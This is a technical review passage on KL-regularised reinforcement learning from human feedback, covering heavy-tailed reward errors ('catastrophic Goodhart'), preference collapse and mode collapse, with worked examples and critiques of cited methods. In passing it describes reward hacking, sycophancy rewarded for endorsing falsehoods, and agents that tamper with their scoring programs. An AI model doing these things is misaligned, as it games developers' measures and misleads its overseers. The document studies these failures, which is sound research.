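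If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then Z, the average of exp(r/β) under that policy, is infinite for every β, so no Gibbs policy exists and the regularised value has no maximum. For example, suppose the reference policy's rewards exceed t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, which gives an average reward of 2. If a new policy produces rewards above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, instead of one in a million, and otherwise behaves like the reference, its expected reward is 22 but its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.08. A policy that instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses has the same expected reward and a divergence of 0.00015.

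If the high scores are errors, the true value of the responses has hardly changed, because almost all of them still come from the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A small KL divergence therefore does not rule out reward hacking, which means scoring highly without doing what the developer wanted. When the reward distribution has light tails, a small divergence does limit how much the expected reward can rise. For example, if rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, a divergence of 0.08 can raise the expected reward by at most 0.4.

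Light-tailed errors are safe if they are also independent of the true value. The weight exp((value + error)/β) is the product of exp(value/β) and exp(error/β). When we average over responses, the error factor cancels, so the true value has the same distribution as under a perfect reward. The error only adds to the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value has no upper limit, its average under the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero.

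They concede that independence probably fails in practice. Sycophancy is one example, since the reward overrates responses precisely because they endorse something false.

Capping the length of responses keeps Z finite, but one bad score can still do similar damage when the penalty is weak. Suppose the running example, where the best genuine response scores 2, also allows a worthless string D that the reference policy produces once in a billion responses. For D to take half the Gibbs policy's probability, the reward model would have to score it 21.8 at β = 1 but only 3.9 at β = 0.1.

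Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring strings, and the best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But it was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would result in a divergence of 13 and raise expected reward by about 0.02.

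These results suggest that the errors of those models were light-tailed, but they do not show that the same is true of later models. A sample of 16,000 would almost certainly miss a string like D, and the search covered only one reward model with short inputs. The experiments are also too old to cover rewards for agents, which can sometimes tamper with the program that scores them.

Limiting the range of the reward removes the problem of heavy tails. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the quantile rewards of QRPO do, the Gibbs policy at β = 0.1 can make a response at most about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. A string with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference policy then appears at most once in 45,000 responses. Pessimism about uncertain rewards also helps, provided the uncertainty estimate is large where the error is large. Changing only the method of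 optimisation may not help, since Kwa and colleagues find a similar dependence on tails when they condition on a high reward.

### Preference collapse

A policy can misrepresent people's preferences even when the reward is exactly right. Suppose 60% of people prefer a suggestion of tea to one of coffee, so the reward gap is log 1.5, or 0.41. The table gives the probability that the Gibbs policy suggests tea.

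| β | Reference suggests tea 50% of the time | Reference suggests tea 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |

Only a uniform reference with β = 1 reproduces the 60%. At β = 0.1, a modest majority becomes nearly unanimous. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the extreme form of this bias, in which the policy almost entirely ignores a minority. They focus on the reference policy. If it almost never gives one of two responses, the trained policy will rarely give that response either, unless the penalty is weak. They show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove this bias.

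They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and computed how likely the reference policy was to give one rather than the other. The result was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. This is weak evidence that the model underrepresents minority opinions, because a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, even if both recommend tea. Measuring a preference for tea would require adding up the probabilities of all the responses that recommend it.

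Xiao and colleagues then ask which penalty would make the policy match the preferences, meaning that π(y|x) is proportional to exp(r(x,y)). They consider objectives of the form

Σ π(y) [r(y) + R(π(y))],

and require the matching policy to be the optimum for every reward. This gives a differential equation for R, and its solution is −log π(y), apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. This is the entropy bonus with β = 1, whose optimum is the plain softmax of the rewards.

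For text, this reference-free softmax can put most of its probability on gibberish. There are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If a gibberish string scores 20 points less than a good one, it is only about 500 million times less likely, which is far too small a penalty to offset the number of gibberish strings. When Xiao and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model this way, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step.

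They therefore keep the usual KL penalty for responses whose reference probability is below a threshold, and use the entropy bonus for the rest. The optimum is again a Gibbs policy, with a reference that treats all responses above the threshold alike. They tested thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. At most ten responses to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.1 or more, so thresholds this high only make sense for individual tokens. Their theorem is about matching whole responses and does not directly cover that case.

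With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the conditional method reduced the average divergence between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. For OPT, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. This divergence is computed on pairs of individual responses, so differences in length also affect it. Llama's average response length grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Its measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so by that measure its text did not become more varied as the match improved.

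### Should a policy match the population?

Labels may split 60–40 because people have firm but different tastes, because everyone is slightly unsure, or because some labellers are wrong. If 40% of labellers believe a false answer, a model that matched the split would give that answer 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore want models to match the split only on prompts that depend on opinion and have no single correct answer.

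Even for those prompts, a user may not want matching. A vegetarian who asks for a restaurant dish gains nothing from a model that recommends steak as often as the public would. The model could ask about the user's diet or offer both options, and most people might prefer that to either recommendation. Matching makes more sense when many answers will be pooled, as when a restaurant chain uses a model to estimate what its customers would order.

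Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an economic argument against building one set of preferences into a model. If the objective is stable and correct, the exponential reweighting of RLHF improves average output quality. If users have different objectives, or objectives change later, one fixed weighting makes the model less useful for the other objectives. Gans prefers to train a predictor without preferences and apply them afterwards, but accepts that building them in can be better when users struggle to turn predictions into good decisions.

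### When the target itself has little variety

Mode collapse occurs when a problem has many good solutions but the policy concentrates on a few of them. Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents this. Those who think it does argue that the exact optimum gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) make this argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* for two models that they train against each other, one to corrupt steps in mathematical solutions and the other to spot the errors.

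The argument is correct, but a positive probability can be negligible. At β = 0.1 in the running example, the Gibbs policy gives A a probability of about five in a billion.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the KL penalty helps determine the target distribution, which may be concentrated whether the penalty uses reverse or forward KL. They therefore regard as misleading the usual explanation of collapse, that reverse KL favours a few modes and forward KL covers them all.

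The 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* lists weak regularisation and equal rewards as common settings where mode collapse happens. The formulas for the two optimal policies show why. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, with β = 0.01. With the usual penalty, β KL(π||π_ref), the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 99.995%. With the swapped penalty, β KL(π_ref||π), it gives that response 95%, which is still very concentrated for such a small difference in reward.

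When two answers have equal rewards, either penalty preserves the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy. If the reference policy writes one correct proof a hundred times less often than another, the trained policy does too, at every β. The policy loses no variety relative to the reference, but training does not favour unusual solutions over common ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, a method that changes the target distribution to one with several modes, so that the training objective directly favours diversity. To make equally good responses equally likely, the reward in the Gibbs formula must include −β log π_ref(y), which cancels the reference policy's preference between them. As with preference matching, this term should apply only to good responses, because otherwise it would also promote gibberish.

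### When training misses a varied target

When correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the target policy cannot explain all of the lost variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites studies in which training raised the accuracy of single answers but lowered the chance that at least one of many samples was correct, sometimes to below the starting model's level. The exact Gibbs policy would not cause this drop, because it raises the probability of a correct answer on every prompt that the reference policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and so raises the chance of success in any number of independent samples. The drop must come from how the policy was fitted to the target, or from training without a KL penalty.

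Dymetman describes how a limited policy class can cause a loss of diversity. As β falls to zero, the Gibbs policy approaches the reference policy filtered to correct answers, but a network may be unable to represent this filtered policy. It can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, since it only has to produce the right token at each step. At small β, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of diversity, so the best policy the network can represent may be nearly deterministic.

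In a toy model that illustrates this, responses consist of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the nine responses whose first and last tokens match are correct. The reference policy produces a correct response 35% of the time. In the trained policy, the choice of last token depends only on the second token, not on the first. The table below describes the policies that Dymetman found by exact gradient ascent.

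| β | Most likely responses |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered reference policy gives about half its probability to correct responses other than 000, 111 and 222, and the trained policy abandons them.

Using forward KL to fit a policy from the same limited class to the filtered policy preserves much more variety. Dymetman sees this as a reason to move away from reverse KL. But the resulting policy is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference. In this example, a developer has to choose between variety and accuracy because the policy class is limited, and changing the divergence does not remove that limitation.

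The policy can collapse even when the policy class is large enough. When Dymetman allowed the last token to depend on both earlier ones, training at small β still tended towards a single response, because the reward for accuracy was so strong in the early steps. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. Gradually lowering β may help, though results from a model with 27 possible responses are weak evidence about language models.

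Dymetman also suggests choosing the target's success rate μ rather than β. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, then

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p)/p).

For a success rate of 90%, this gives β = 0.23 when p is 10% and β = 0.45 when p is 50%. The same β can therefore produce different success rates for different models and prompts.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace collapse to the way policies change during training. If each response has its own score in a softmax, gradient ascent on expected reward changes the log-odds of response i against response j at the rate

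p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where p is a response's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Of two equally good responses, the more likely one gets the larger push and pulls further ahead.

Suppose two correct responses start with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.7 goes to wrong responses, which we can treat as one. When the error rate has fallen to 1%, the odds between the two correct responses have grown from 2:1 to about 14:1, and at an error rate of 0.1% they are about 43:1. Sinha and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but when the correct responses have equal rewards, it slows as the errors disappear. The average reward approaches the reward for a correct response, so the updates that raise the two correct responses shrink.

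The theorem concerns only expected reward, so they also go too far in presenting the result as independent of KL regularisation. With a KL penalty, the adjusted reward r − β log(π/π_ref) replaces r, so a response that has gained too much relative to the reference has a lower adjusted reward than its rival. Exact gradient ascent in this setting then ends at the Gibbs policy, where the two responses have their original odds of 2 to 1. The theorem does help explain why collapse occurs in training recipes that drop the penalty, and why a very weak penalty may act too slowly to prevent it.

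### Remedies for poor fitting

IPS-GRPO, a method from Sinha and colleagues, divides each response's reward by the response's estimated probability, which removes the advantage of being common. It estimates that probability from how often the same outcome appears in a group of samples. It also changes the target distribution, making probabilities proportional to rewards instead of to their exponentials.

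This suits rewards with a natural zero, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but not Bradley–Terry scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would give probabilities of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, while the equivalent rewards 10, 11 and 12 would give 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36.

In a two-dimensional grid task with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while IPS-GRPO found all four and had about a ninth of GRPO's distance from the target distribution. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, with the distance falling from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Sinha and colleagues also report that IPS-GRPO collapsed less and performed at least as well in language-model reasoning and molecule generation.

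Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame mode collapse on reverse KL fitting and try to approximate forward KL fitting instead. Their method, DMPO, samples a group of responses and computes two softmaxes over them, one from their rewards and one from the policy's average log-probability per token for each response. It adds the squared difference between the two to the GRPO loss. DMPO scored 43.9% and GRPO 40.1% on hard optimisation problems such as route planning, where the score reflects how close a solution is to the best known. On a version with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. Accuracy in mathematics improved by 2.0%.

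These measure quality, so they are only indirect evidence of greater variety. DMPO also does not aim at the Gibbs distribution over whole responses, although Li and colleagues state that it does in the limit. Because it matches averages per token, the log-odds between two 100-token responses would be 100 times as large as in the reward softmax. Responses of the same length with equal rewards would be equally likely, but a small difference in reward would make one response far more likely than the other. Because DMPO samples its groups from the current policy, it cannot bring back a kind of solution that the policy has stopped producing.

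Dymetman cites more direct evidence from Kruszewski and colleagues (2026), who fit policies to the filtered reference using a family of divergences ranging from forward to reverse KL. Answers became more accurate but less diverse as the divergence moved towards reverse KL.

Forward KL fitting also requires examples of every behaviour worth keeping. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves this for mixtures of bell curves, where each curve represents one kind of behaviour. If the training data come from only some of the curves, the best forward KL fit gives the others zero weight. Reverse KL fitting to a target that includes the old behaviour disturbs a curve that already matches the target only to the extent that it overlaps with others. A developer who fits a model to a sample of correct answers can therefore lose every type of solution that the sample omits,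 even though forward KL has a reputation for covering all modes.
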